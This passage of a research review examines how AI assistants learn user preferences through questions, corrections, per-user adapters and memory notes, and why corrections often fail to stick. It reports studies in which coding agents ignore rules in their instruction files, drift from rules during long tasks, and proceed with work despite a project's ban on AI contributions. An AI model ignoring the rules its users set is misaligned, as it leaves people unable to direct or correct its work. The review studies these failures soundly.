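The agents first learned each user's preferences from scratch, then took a test on new tasks without asking questions or receiving corrections. Next, the researchers inverted the household preferences, so that Alex now wanted an energy drink when drowsy, and randomly reshuffled the shoppers' preferences. The agents learned again from the original learning tasks and took a second test. Each phase had 1,200 household tasks and 900 shopping tasks.

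| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

These are success rates in the two tests, from the paper's table. (The paper's text gives 67.9% and 70.5% as household results after the change, but the table lists them as results before it.)

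After the change, the household agent that could only ask questions scored 35.7%, below the 44.8% of the agent with no memory, because what it had learned now made it perform worse. The full system scored 68.8%.

The agent with no memory improved from 32.3% to 44.8% without learning anything. The inverted preferences were probably easier to guess, since an energy drink is a more obvious choice for a drowsy person than herbal tea. Comparing agents within a column is therefore safer than comparing one agent's scores before and after the change.

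The full system's lead over corrections alone was small, at half a percentage point in the household tasks after the change (well within the margin of error) and 3.4 points in shopping. Questions helped more during learning, when the full system made fewer mistakes on the way to a similar final score. That is a real benefit, because the user has to put up with the mistakes made along the way.

In the shopping tasks, the agent that could only ask questions scored 56.0% after the change, about twice the score of the agent with no memory. This doesn't fit the simple account of stale memory. Random reshuffling leaves some old notes correct by chance, which may explain why they did less damage than in the household tasks. It doesn't explain why the agent did better than before the change, an improvement that Liang and colleagues don't discuss.

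### Why the agent stopped asking

The paper includes transcripts for a simulated user called Avery, who asks for a favourite drink. At first the agent's memory is empty, so it asks, and Avery chooses herbal tea. Later Avery's favourite changes to coffee, and Avery makes the same request. The agent finds the note about herbal tea, concludes that the request is clear, and fetches the tea. Without corrections, nothing leads it to ask again. The full system makes the same mistake, but Avery objects, and it replaces the note.

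The agent was following its instructions, which include a worked example of an agent that finds "favorite drink is Coke" in memory and picks up the Coke without asking. The household agent that could only ask questions still scored below the agent with no memory when the researchers used GPT-4.1 as the agent, when they used it as the user, and when they changed how the memory was stored.

Liang and colleagues conclude that corrections are necessary when preferences drift, but their proof covers only agents that ask when they are unsure. An agent could also check occasionally whether an old preference still holds, which the researchers didn't test. If it checked one preference before every tenth task, it would ask ten questions over 100 tasks. Two changes at random moments in that period would cause about nine mistakes on average, compared with two if the user corrected the first mistake after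 each change. That might be acceptable for one important preference, but users would quickly tire of the questions if the assistant had 200 preferences to check.

Assistants that offer help unprompted can have a similar problem. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) warn that such an assistant may make fewer and fewer suggestions, and so get less and less feedback, if it learns only from how the user responds to them. Their desktop assistant, Coco, watches the user's screen and uses these responses to learn when to offer help. It also searches its record of past activity for moments when it stayed silent but the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help.

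Ten people used Coco for a week. Its timing score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines how many suggestions were welcome with how many requests for help Coco anticipated. The true figures may be lower, because people sometimes want help without asking for it. The study did not test Coco without the search for missed moments, so it is unclear how much that search contributed.

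### Whether people correct mistakes

The formula assumes that users answer questions truthfully, object to the first mistake after each change in preference, and say enough for the agent to work out the right action. The simulated users nearly met these assumptions. In shopping, a program checked every purchase and named the feature that was wrong. Avery announced the change with the words "now I prefer", one of the phrases that a prompt in PAHF lists as signs of drift.

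In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether real people notice an assistant's mistakes, and whether questions beforehand make a difference. Their 180 participants each considered three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant gave one correct answer and two that each broke a requirement shown on the screen. For example, it recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant followed those preferences even in its wrong answers.

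| Response to the wrong answers | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Later said they had noticed the mistake | 50% | 40% |
| Pointed out the mistake in a written request | 38% | 30% |

Only the difference in acceptance was statistically significant. Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and spent less time reading, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81. They were also more likely to miss mistakes in the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about, pointing out 23% of those mistakes and 37% of mistakes elsewhere. Someone who has just told the assistant they want to install the lock themselves may consider installation settled and overlook the delivery date.

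So questions may make users less likely to correct mistakes, an effect missing from the formula, which just adds the two kinds of mistake together. This effect would have to be very large to cancel the benefit of asking. If a user corrects each mistake with probability $c$, independently of the others, the assistant makes $1/c$ mistakes on average after a change of preference, instead of one. That is 2.6 mistakes if $c$ is 38% and 3.3 if it is 30%. For two changes, the drop from 38% to 30% adds about 1.4 mistakes, while the first question per ambiguous task removed 15 in the example above.

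Real users may catch more or fewer mistakes than these participants, who knew they had to evaluate the answers and had the requirements beside them, but weren't spending their own money. If $c$ is close to zero, corrections no longer limit the damage, and the number of mistakes again grows with the number of tasks. This could happen with the shortlist, because the manager never sees the rejected applicants.

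People who notice a mistake may not correct it in a way that lasts. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), users mostly reacted to the latest answer and said just enough to move the task forward. Inexperienced users often abandoned the conversation, and one hadn't known they could give feedback. *PersonaForge* (2026) used a list of correction phrases and found that users explicitly pointed out errors in 38.7% of longer sessions with AI agents. Corrections are therefore common, but this figure doesn't measure the share of mistakes that users correct.

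A correction can be timely and truthful but still incomplete, for example if Kate asked for tea without mentioning that she was sleepy. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that PAHF does not explicitly handle mistaken or conflicting corrections.

### How many questions people will answer

The best direct evidence comes from *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav, Cherep and colleagues, 2026). In its preregistered study, 76 people described a picture so that an assistant could recreate it. The assistant asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and participants could stop at any time. Across 456 rounds, participants answered a median of three questions, and the middle half of rounds had between one and five answers.

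The number of questions people answered depended on the quality of the questions. Half of the rounds used an ordinary small language model, and the other half used the same model after the researchers had trained it, with simulated users, to ask about missing details. People answered an average of 4.90 questions with the ordinary model and 2.81 with the trained one, yet the trained model's pictures matched the originals better. Its questions were longer, but its rounds took about seven and a half minutes instead of nine. Pranav and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they feel they have communicated enough. If so, the figure of three partly reflects when people were satisfied, and they might have had the patience to answer more.

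Three may also be too high for everyday use. The participants were paid and could earn a bonus for good results, and they usually knew the answer because they had the picture in front of them. A manager who has to decide on the spot whether a two-page CV matters has a harder task, and may get similar questions from the assistant all day.

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when developers limit an agent's questions. They ran eight models on customer service and shopping tasks with simulated users. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per conversation.

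| Limit on questions | Reduction in cost to the user's attention | Share of the benefit from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

The agents kept 86% to 94% of their total task score under these limits, but this overstates how well they coped, because they could earn much of the score without asking anything. Telling them to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%.

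Each question adds one unit to the measure of demand on the user's attention, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. A question is worth asking if the task requires the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or look it up. When two professional annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they usually found the one whose questions were less worth asking more tiring. The length of the questions made little difference.

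Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the cost by another 13%, with little loss in score. Models also varied widely in how many questions they asked and how much asking helped. On telephone support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and scored 5.5 points higher than without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher.

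There is less evidence from products in daily use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary, and the analysis doesn't show how many questions people would have preferred.

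A person may also be supervising several agents at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows with a mathematical model that the best time for an agent to ask then depends on both its own uncertainty and what the other agents need.

To choose between asking and waiting for a correction, a developer has to assign a penalty to each. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026), which uses Liang and colleagues' tasks, sets a penalty of 0.08 for a question and 0.15 for a correction. These are assumptions rather than measured values, but they show how the choice works. In the example with 100 tasks, asking a first question for each ambiguous task would add 2.4 in question penalties and remove 2.25 in correction penalties, so the two would nearly balance even before counting any harm from wrong actions. Asking a third question would also add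 2.4 but remove only 0.56.

A fixed penalty for mistakes suits drinks better than job applications, because Avery sees a wrong drink at once and can send it back. The manager has no such chance to notice and reverse a wrong rejection, so the assistant should ask about CV length even if it is fairly sure of the answer.

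## Training a model's weights on one user

A note works well for a preference that fits in a sentence, such as "wants one-page reports". The manager's writing style is harder to record. The manager might write very short openings, put a figure in every heading and save bad news for the second paragraph, and may be unaware of some of these habits. A note such as "direct but polite" would also describe thousands of other people. The assistant could reread the manager's old reports before writing each new one, but the reports take up space in the model's input and cost money to process every time.

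A developer can instead train the model on the old reports, so that their patterns end up in its weights. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) explains that this is attractive because retrieval supplies only the few past records that most resemble the new task, while training can use the whole history, even one too long for the model's input.

In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) compared training a model on a writer's earlier texts with retrieving passages from them, using the work of 50 fiction writers. Training a small model raised the probability it gave each token of the writer's unseen text by about 60%, while retrieval raised it by only 6%. But training lost its advantage when Deng repeated the test with a different model, so it doesn't always capture style better than retrieval.

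### How a per-user adapter works

Retraining all of a model's weights for each person would mean storing a complete model for everyone. A per-user adapter leaves the shared weights alone and adds a small correction to them. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), works on weight matrices, the large tables of numbers by which a model's layers multiply their input. If $W$ is one of these matrices, the adapted version is

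$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are much thinner matrices. Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096. Together they contain 65,536 new numbers, about 0.4% as many as $W$.

The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, so adding it can change every number in $W$, but only in a restricted way. For an input $x$, the layer computes $Wx + BAx$. $A$ reduces the 4,096 numbers in the input to eight, and $B$ expands those eight into a correction to the output. A higher rank allows more complicated corrections but takes more storage.

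Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) writes the goal for user $u$ as

$$\Delta W_u^* = \arg\min_{\Delta W} \mathcal{L}(\Psi \oplus \Delta W, \mathcal{H}_u),$$

where $\Psi$ is the shared model, $\Delta W$ is the adapter, $\mathcal{H}_u$ is the user's history, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the adapted model predicts that history. The company can keep one copy of the model and load the manager's $A$ and $B$ whenever the manager sends a request.

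### Training an adapter or generating one

*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduces OPPU, a method that trains a separate adapter for each user. The researchers tested it with Llama-2-7B, a fairly small open model, on seven tasks from LaMP, a benchmark of people's past writing and choices. For each task, they chose the 100 users with the longest histories as test users.

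In film tagging, the model has to choose the tag a particular user would give a film. Its accuracy was 47.8% without personalisation, 58.7% with one retrieved record, 60.0% with an adapter and 62.6% with both. But one retrieved tweet helped more than the adapter when the task was to paraphrase tweets in the user's style. Across all seven tasks, using both improved on retrieval alone by an average of 2.5%.

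Adapters had a clearer advantage when the history contained nothing similar to the request. Tan and colleagues kept only each user's 100 least relevant records and asked the model which of two papers an author would cite. Retrieval then scored 62.6%, below the 65.9% scored by the model without personalisation, while the adapter stayed at 68.3%.

OPPU needs a training run for every user, and another when their preferences change. It also trains on the user's entire history, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it has no way to handle conflicts within that history. If the manager wrote long reports for years before getting a boss who likes short ones, the adapter could easily still favor long reports.

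A hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another, avoids a separate training run for each user. Developers train it once on data from many users, and it can then turn a new user's examples directly into $A$ and $B$. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) describes a phone-based design in which each example pairs a request with the response the user wanted. The phone generates the adapter once, or at most occasionally, and can then delete the hypernetwork to save space.

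A generated adapter may not be very personal, though. P2P, the method in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, first condenses the user's history into a written profile. In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared P2P's adapters for different users and found an average similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the adapters point in exactly the same direction.

Users can also share adapters. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter each for warm, impersonal, concise and thorough answers. Each adapter wrote answers, and another model, the critic, explained what to change. A frozen copy of the original model read this critique and a description of the intended style, and the adapter learned to match the copy's next-token probabilities. If the critic found nothing to change, the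 adapter didn't learn from that answer. A small classifier called a router learned to choose one adapter, or combine two, based on the wording of a request.

On 499 requests, a model judge gave this system a 61.7% win rate (counting ties as half) over one that described the same styles in the prompt. Its win rate against adapters trained without critiques was 59.6%. Combining the warm and concise adapters beat the concise adapter alone 72% of the time, but combining warm and thorough narrowly lost to thorough alone.

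The router's only input is the current request or conversation, and the researchers had rewritten each request to express a preference. The manager would therefore have to ask for brevity every time, or a memory system would have to add the preference to the request. The four styles also can't cover a rule such as "one page for reports, but ignore the length of CVs".

### Updating the adapter as the user changes

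WASP, the system by Xie and colleagues, keeps a fixed-size numerical representation of each user. When a new batch of up to eight records arrives, a hypernetwork combines it with this representation to generate a new adapter. Because WASP doesn't reread older records, an update takes no more computation after years of use than at the start. Storage stays at 8.7 megabytes per user. For a history of 20,000 tokens, retraining an OPPU adapter takes more than 100 times as much computation as a WASP update.

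Xie and colleagues first tested a version that generates one adapter from a fixed history, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the table, accuracy is averaged over three tasks: predicting citations (200 test users), sorting news articles (32) and tagging films (92 or 93). Word overlap between the model's text and what the user wrote is averaged over six writing tasks with 100 to 200 users each. The "unusual users" are those who differed most from the people in the training data.

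| Method | Accuracy, random users | Accuracy, unusual users | Word overlap, random users | Word overlap, unusual users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 55.7% | 56.1% | 0.360 | 0.361 |
| Full history in the input | 62.5% | 62.1% | 0.358 | 0.378 |
| Retrieval | 52.6% | 54.3% | 0.354 | 0.362 |
| One adapter per user (OPPU) | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.360 | 0.362 |
| WASP | 74.2% | 70.2% | 0.370 | 0.369 |

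WASP is much more accurate, but writing scores barely differ between methods, and using the full history worked better for unusual users. This is disappointing because WASP's main appeal is that it might learn habits people can't describe.

The comparison is probably also unfair to retrieval, which did worse than no personalisation. Before the test, the researchers trained the shared model on the tasks without showing it any user histories, so it had no practice at using retrieved records. Retrieval did help when Tan and colleagues trained a separate version for it. The same objection applies to using the full history, but when the researchers omitted the preliminary training, WASP still scored 71.2% for random users, compared with 61.5% for the full history.

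They then tested the updating version on records in date order, with 200 users per task. On predicting people's next Amazon reviews, WASP scored 0.336 for word overlap, compared with 0.326 for OPPU and 0.287 for the full history. For scientific abstracts, the scores were 0.405, 0.392 and 0.403 respectively, and the full history scored highest on two of the four measures of text quality. The tests didn't include retrieval.

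To test how models handle changed preferences, Xie and colleagues invented users who liked or disliked four film genres and later reversed some of these preferences. OPPU, retrained on the whole contradictory history, predicted the reversed preferences correctly 51.4% of the time, which is about chance. WASP got all of them right and kept 99.7% of the preferences that the update hadn't mentioned. However, WASP had been trained on 96,000 episodes of the same kind, and every record stated outright whether the user liked the film, which is much stronger evidence of a preference than a manager gradually starting to write shorter reports.

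### Learning when users say little

These methods learn from records of what users wrote or chose, but an assistant in use often gets no reaction to its answers. *COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to predict the user's score for an answer and uses this prediction when the user doesn't give one. Each user has ten "virtual tokens" instead of an adapter. These are sets of numbers that the system places before the request as if they were words. COPE also keeps training the weights that all users share.

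Cao and colleagues tested it on a very small model with 256 simulated users. Each user made 51 requests, three in each of 17 areas such as travel or music, and gave written feedback and a score 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The table shows results on new tasks involving preferences the users had already revealed. Scores are out of 10, and an incomplete answer gets zero.

| Method | 25% feedback | 50% feedback | 75% feedback |
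|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Written profile | 3.57 | 3.65 | 3.69 |
| Written profile and training | 4.45 | 4.47 | 4.69 |
| COPE | 4.58 | 4.69 | 4.74 |
| COPE and retrieval | 5.08 | 5.23 | 5.36 |

COPE's score fell by only 0.16 points when feedback was reduced from 75% to 25%. Cao and colleagues also compared pairs of answers, excluding pairs that either the model or the simulated user scored equally. The model's predictions ranked the answers in the same order as the simulated user 73% of the time. In the other 27%, the system could reinforce the worse answer if the user gave no feedback.

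Most of the benefit in COPE came from the shared weights. Adding training to the written profile raised the score by 0.8 to 1.0 points, while replacing the profile with virtual tokens added only 0.05 to 0.22. COPE is therefore better evidence for training on many users' feedback than for giving each user private weights.

Real people showed a similar pattern. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier. Each person compared four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. They preferred the first answer from the version trained with their own virtual tokens in 31.8% of trials, the version trained on everyone's pooled ratings in 28.5%, the original model in 22.0%, and the version given a written description of the user in 17.7%.

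After longer conversations, people rated the individually trained model only 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one. The original dataset contained about 46 ratings per person, and more ratings might have produced a larger difference. People liked both trained models partly because their answers were longer and more flattering. The written descriptions did badly largely because the model gave shorter answers when it had a description, so the result doesn't show that notes are useless.

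Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant. Even when it read that person's actual conversations, it picked their favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about COPE and Persona Learning from Feedback, which both rely on models to judge what an individual would prefer.

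### What an assistant can learn with frozen weights

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) kept the model's weights fixed. Their agent attempted each of 97 banking tasks four times with a simulated customer. After every attempt, it received feedback and could write a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" to look up later. In one condition, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. In the other, it also received a correction after each failure, containing the full sequence of actions that would have worked.

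Without memory, an agent using Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. The one-bit verdict raised this to 10.3%, and corrections raised it to 17.0%. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, corrections raised success from 24.8% to 39.7%. All the agents could already search about 700 documents on the bank's policies, so the gains came from the rules they had written.

The first attempts lower these averages, because the agent had learned little by then. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. It also solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved, compared with 5 when it received a one-bit verdict. The agent can learn from a verdict that it chose the wrong procedure, but it still has to find the right one.

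These results come from employees of a company that develops the memory system, who ran each condition once. The feedback was always right, and the corrections were far more complete than a manager's "too long, one page please". Tablan and colleagues also did not compare their agent with one whose weights they had trained. Bank procedures are easy to write as when-then rules, so the study provides little evidence about whether notes could capture the manager's style. It does show that an agent can learn a lot without changes to its weights.

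Notes can also move between models. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it used rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had written, a higher rate than with its own rules. An adapter works only with the model it was made for, so the company has to retrain or regenerate everyone's adapters when it replaces that model.

### Forgetting, testing and deleting

Training on a narrow set of examples can damage abilities the model already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. When Deng trained adapters on 50 people's real product reviews, the adapters predicted the right star rating 31.5% of the time. Always guessing the most common rating would have scored 59.5%. About a fifth of the answers weren't whole numbers from 1 to 5, which the task required. Allowing only valid ratings fixed the problem, which suggests that training had damaged the model's ability to follow instructions.

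More careful training can avoid most of this. Cao and colleagues found no general loss of ability after 51 rounds of updates. Shen and colleagues' adapters lowered scores on an instruction-following test from 86.5% to 85.4% on one model and from 80.2% to 78.7% on another. Neither drop was statistically significant.

An adapter can also learn about a user without learning to answer as the user would. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained one for each of 150 people on web pages from their search histories. Each adapter was better at predicting pages its owner had visited than pages other people had visited. But it was no better at picking the owner's answers to general-knowledge questions, and where the owner had answered wrongly, it became less likely to choose that answer.

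Adapters are particularly weak on facts about the user. Deng asked models about things that 50 invented users had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. The correct answer was that the subject hadn't come up. A system using retrieval gave that answer 99.0% of the time, and one using adapters gave it 8.7% of the time. Giving the adapters the same instruction as the retrieval system, to admit when something hadn't come up, raised their score to 53.3%. An adapter has no equivalent of an empty search result, so the model tends to invent something plausible, and might well do so if asked about the manager's rule for CVs.

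Safety testing is also harder. Tablan and colleagues point out that each change to the weights requires a new evaluation. Notes can also cause bad behaviour, but the company can test one shared model with many kinds of notes. With per-user adapters, a million users would have a million slightly different models, and WASP can replace each of them after every eight records. Shared adapters are much easier to check. The four styles in Persona Learning from Feedback allow only eight settings (four single styles and four pairs), so a company could test them all.

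Removing one lesson from an adapter is hard because every example in the manager's history may have influenced the same numbers in $A$ and $B$. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a lesson spread through the weights is hard to trace, limit, expire or delete, and that a passing reaction can become a lasting habit. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most agents in use keep what they learn in stores that people can inspect, partly because lessons are hard to delete from weights.

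Generated adapters partly solve this problem. *vSFT* (2026) notes that a system can store and edit an adapter as text and turn it into weights only when needed. The manager could then delete a sentence and generate a new adapter from the remaining text, though someone would still have to test whether the behaviour had gone. This works only if the system keeps the text. WASP saves computation by not going back to old records, but to remove one report's influence it would have to start again and process all the others, so someone must have kept them.

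## Why a correction often fails to change later behaviour

Suppose a coding agent finishes a task and the programmer tells it, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." A week later, on a different task, the agent leaves debug files again. The correction could have failed at any of four points, and the result would look the same to the programmer.

| Point of failure | What happened to the correction |
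|---|---|
| Not stored | The system took it as a remark about that one task, or nothing saved it before the session ended |
| Not retrieved | Memory contains it, but the search for notes relevant to the new task missed it |
| Retrieved but ignored | The model had it in its input and did something else |
| Forgotten during a long task | The agent followed it at first, then stopped as the work went on |

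Better storage and search could fix the first two problems, but the other two can happen even with a perfect memory. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where agents work for a long time and leave files that researchers can inspect.

### Having the rule in view

The debug files example comes from *TellOnce* (2026) by Zhou, Guo and colleagues. They examined 32 very long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months and found 142 cases in which the person corrected an agent. They turned 19 of these cases into test tasks with 29 checks, such as whether temporary files remained at the end. The tasks didn't state the person's preferences, so an agent could learn them only from material the researchers supplied, built from the other 123 cases.

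| What the agent had besides the task | Checks passed (average of six models) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a standard memory system | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules in plain language | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with a stated scope, and checks during the work | 70.1% |

The 12.5-point gap between Mem0 and the full list roughly measures what the memory system lost in storage and retrieval. The measure is rough because the researchers wrote the rules by hand, probably more clearly than Mem0 wrote its notes.

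Even with all the rules in view, so that they didn't have to store or retrieve any, the agents failed 45% of the checks. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it. Others treated it as less important than finishing the task. Removing the irrelevant rules made no real difference, so the length of the list probably wasn't the problem.

These percentages may be unusually low. They reflect one person's preferences, which Zhou and colleagues chose because agents had repeatedly violated them. The comparison between conditions is more informative than any single percentage.

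### Remembering an allergy and recommending peanuts

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) found a similar gap in everyday conversation in *Know It, Act on It*. In their main example, a user asks a chatbot to polish an email that happens to mention a peanut allergy, and the memory system correctly stores the allergy. In a later session, the user asks for a Thai dish, and the chatbot recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

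One study tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 invented people, with two tests for each preference. The "Know" test asked about the preference directly, for instance "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The "Act" test set a task that the preference should affect, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning the preference.

When users stated a preference outright, GPT-4o recalled it 99.0% of the time but acted on it only 37.7% of the time. The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the whole history in its input, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it remembered, averaged over three ways of expressing them. The systems were worst at acting on health preferences, where mistakes can do the most harm.

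Mem0, a memory system, narrowed the gap. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, used 16.3% of what it remembered when given the full history and 54.6% when given Mem0's notes. Short notes were apparently easier to act on than a long transcript. But when users mentioned preferences only in passing, as with the allergy in the email, even the best system recalled just 56.1% of them.

To find out where the failures came from, Feng and colleagues took the 722 cases in which the system with Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They first gave the model the original conversation, which fixed 31% of the cases, so the search had missed the relevant material in those. Then they gave it the preference as a plain sentence, such as "This user has a pollen allergy", which fixed another 53%. In the remaining 16%, the model failed even when given the sentence.

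A system can therefore store a fact and still fail to retrieve it. A note about allergies resembles a question about allergies but not a request for a Thai dish, so a search based on that request can miss the note. When users had stated the preference outright, failed searches accounted for almost half of the cases.

A plain statement helped much more here than in the coding diagnostic, perhaps because one sentence beside a short request is easier to follow than one of many rules during a long programming task. The Act test may also have been too strict. An answer passed only if a language model judged that it reflected the preference better than the tested model's answer without memory, so a suitable answer could fail when both were equally good. Feng and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, for most of the systems.

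### Whether written instruction files help

Programmers can bypass the memory system by putting their rules in a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the project's main folder. Many coding agents load this file automatically at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 public projects have one.

Even a written rule may never reach the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes some that load a subfolder's instruction file only when the agent reads something in that subfolder. Rules in other documents are less likely to reach the model. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents working on open-source projects with policies on AI contributions opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

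Showing the agents the rule helped with some rules but not others. When the researchers quoted the project's requirement to disclose AI use, two of the four agents complied about three-quarters of the time. When they quoted a ban on AI contributions, three of the four never declined the work, and the fourth declined 10% of the time. An agent can disclose its involvement and still finish the task, but it can't follow a ban without declining the task.

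The largest study of real projects is *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) by Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues. They collected 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made while those files were in force. They had a language model write small programs to test whether each commit followed each instruction, and succeeded for 2,053 instructions. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. Few instructions were near this average, though, because agents followed 54.4% of them every time and 37.3% never.

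This split is partly an artefact of small samples, because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits and a quarter had just one. But Voria and colleagues still found it among instructions with at least five. The measurements are less reliable, because a manual check found that only 67 of 94 test programs correctly represented the instruction. The study also didn't compare these agents with agents that lacked the files, so some of the compliance may be what the agents would have done anyway. It also leaves out instructions such as "run the linter" (a program that checks code for errors and style), because a commit doesn't show whether the agent obeyed.

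Controlled experiments have mostly measured instead whether instruction files help agents solve programming tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four agents on 138 tasks from projects with their own instruction files and on 300 tasks from a standard benchmark. Files that the agents generated themselves raised costs by 20% to 23% and didn't improve the success rate. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and raised costs by up to 19%.

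The agents did act on these files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, likewise found no measurable effect on success in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. The near misses that Khatri examined came from design or implementation mistakes, which the instruction file couldn't have prevented. But with only 17 tasks, the experiment would have had just a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

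One project's file did change how Claude Code worked. It included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With this warning, the agent ran the full set 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner. Khatri noticed this only after the main analysis, and the sample was tiny.

So these experiments don't show that instruction files are useless. A rule about debug files can't make a program pass its tests, and the programmer didn't write it to do that. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) also warns that some files include false statements, or describe the code as developers would like it to be, which may hide the benefit of accurate ones. Agents may also follow a file too closely. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an out-of-date file in about 90% of choices,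 unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix.

### How a rule fades during a long task

Many programmers believe that an agent will overlook a rule if its configuration file is too long or the rule is in the middle. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The file told the agent to begin every function, a self-contained block of code, with the comment "@tracked". No agent wrote this comment without the file, so every instance was a response to the rule.

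The length of the file made no detectable difference to compliance, which was between 60% and 68% for files of 25 to 500 lines. The position of the rule and splitting the instructions across several files had no detectable effect either. Even adding a second file with a contradictory instruction left compliance at 64%.

The amount of work the agent had already done did affect compliance. On average, each additional function reduced the odds that the agent would follow the rule by 5.6%. If an agent had a 70% chance of following the rule in its first function, a steady decline at this rate would reduce the chance to 51% by the fifteenth. The actual decline was uneven. When the agent built an analytics page, it followed the rule in one kind of file in 98% of the first three functions, 66% of the next twelve and 14% of later ones. When it built a login system, compliance did not decline steadily.

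This is the clearest evidence of forgetting during a task, because the agent had followed the same rule earlier in the session. But McMillan hadn't planned to look for it, and a rule about a trivial comment is easier to check, and perhaps easier to drop, than most rules.

A similar pattern appeared outside programming. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines a chatbot that helped participants in a randomised trial reflect on their experiences. The chatbot strayed further from its instructions as sessions went on. It also followed rules with a countable limit much better than rules about how to behave. When told to "avoid long responses", it wrote an average of 3.8 sentences per message, compared with 2.3 when given a limit of two sentences. Instructions to challenge participants had little effect. On this evidence, a correction such as "keep reports to one page" is more likely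 to be followed than "be more direct".

### How developers correct agents in practice

Developers spend much of their time with coding agents correcting them. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. The programmers objected to the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%. These objections include reports that the code didn't work, so only some could teach the agent a preference. The researchers call the most common type of user the "expert nitpicker", someone who has a stable goal and corrects the details.

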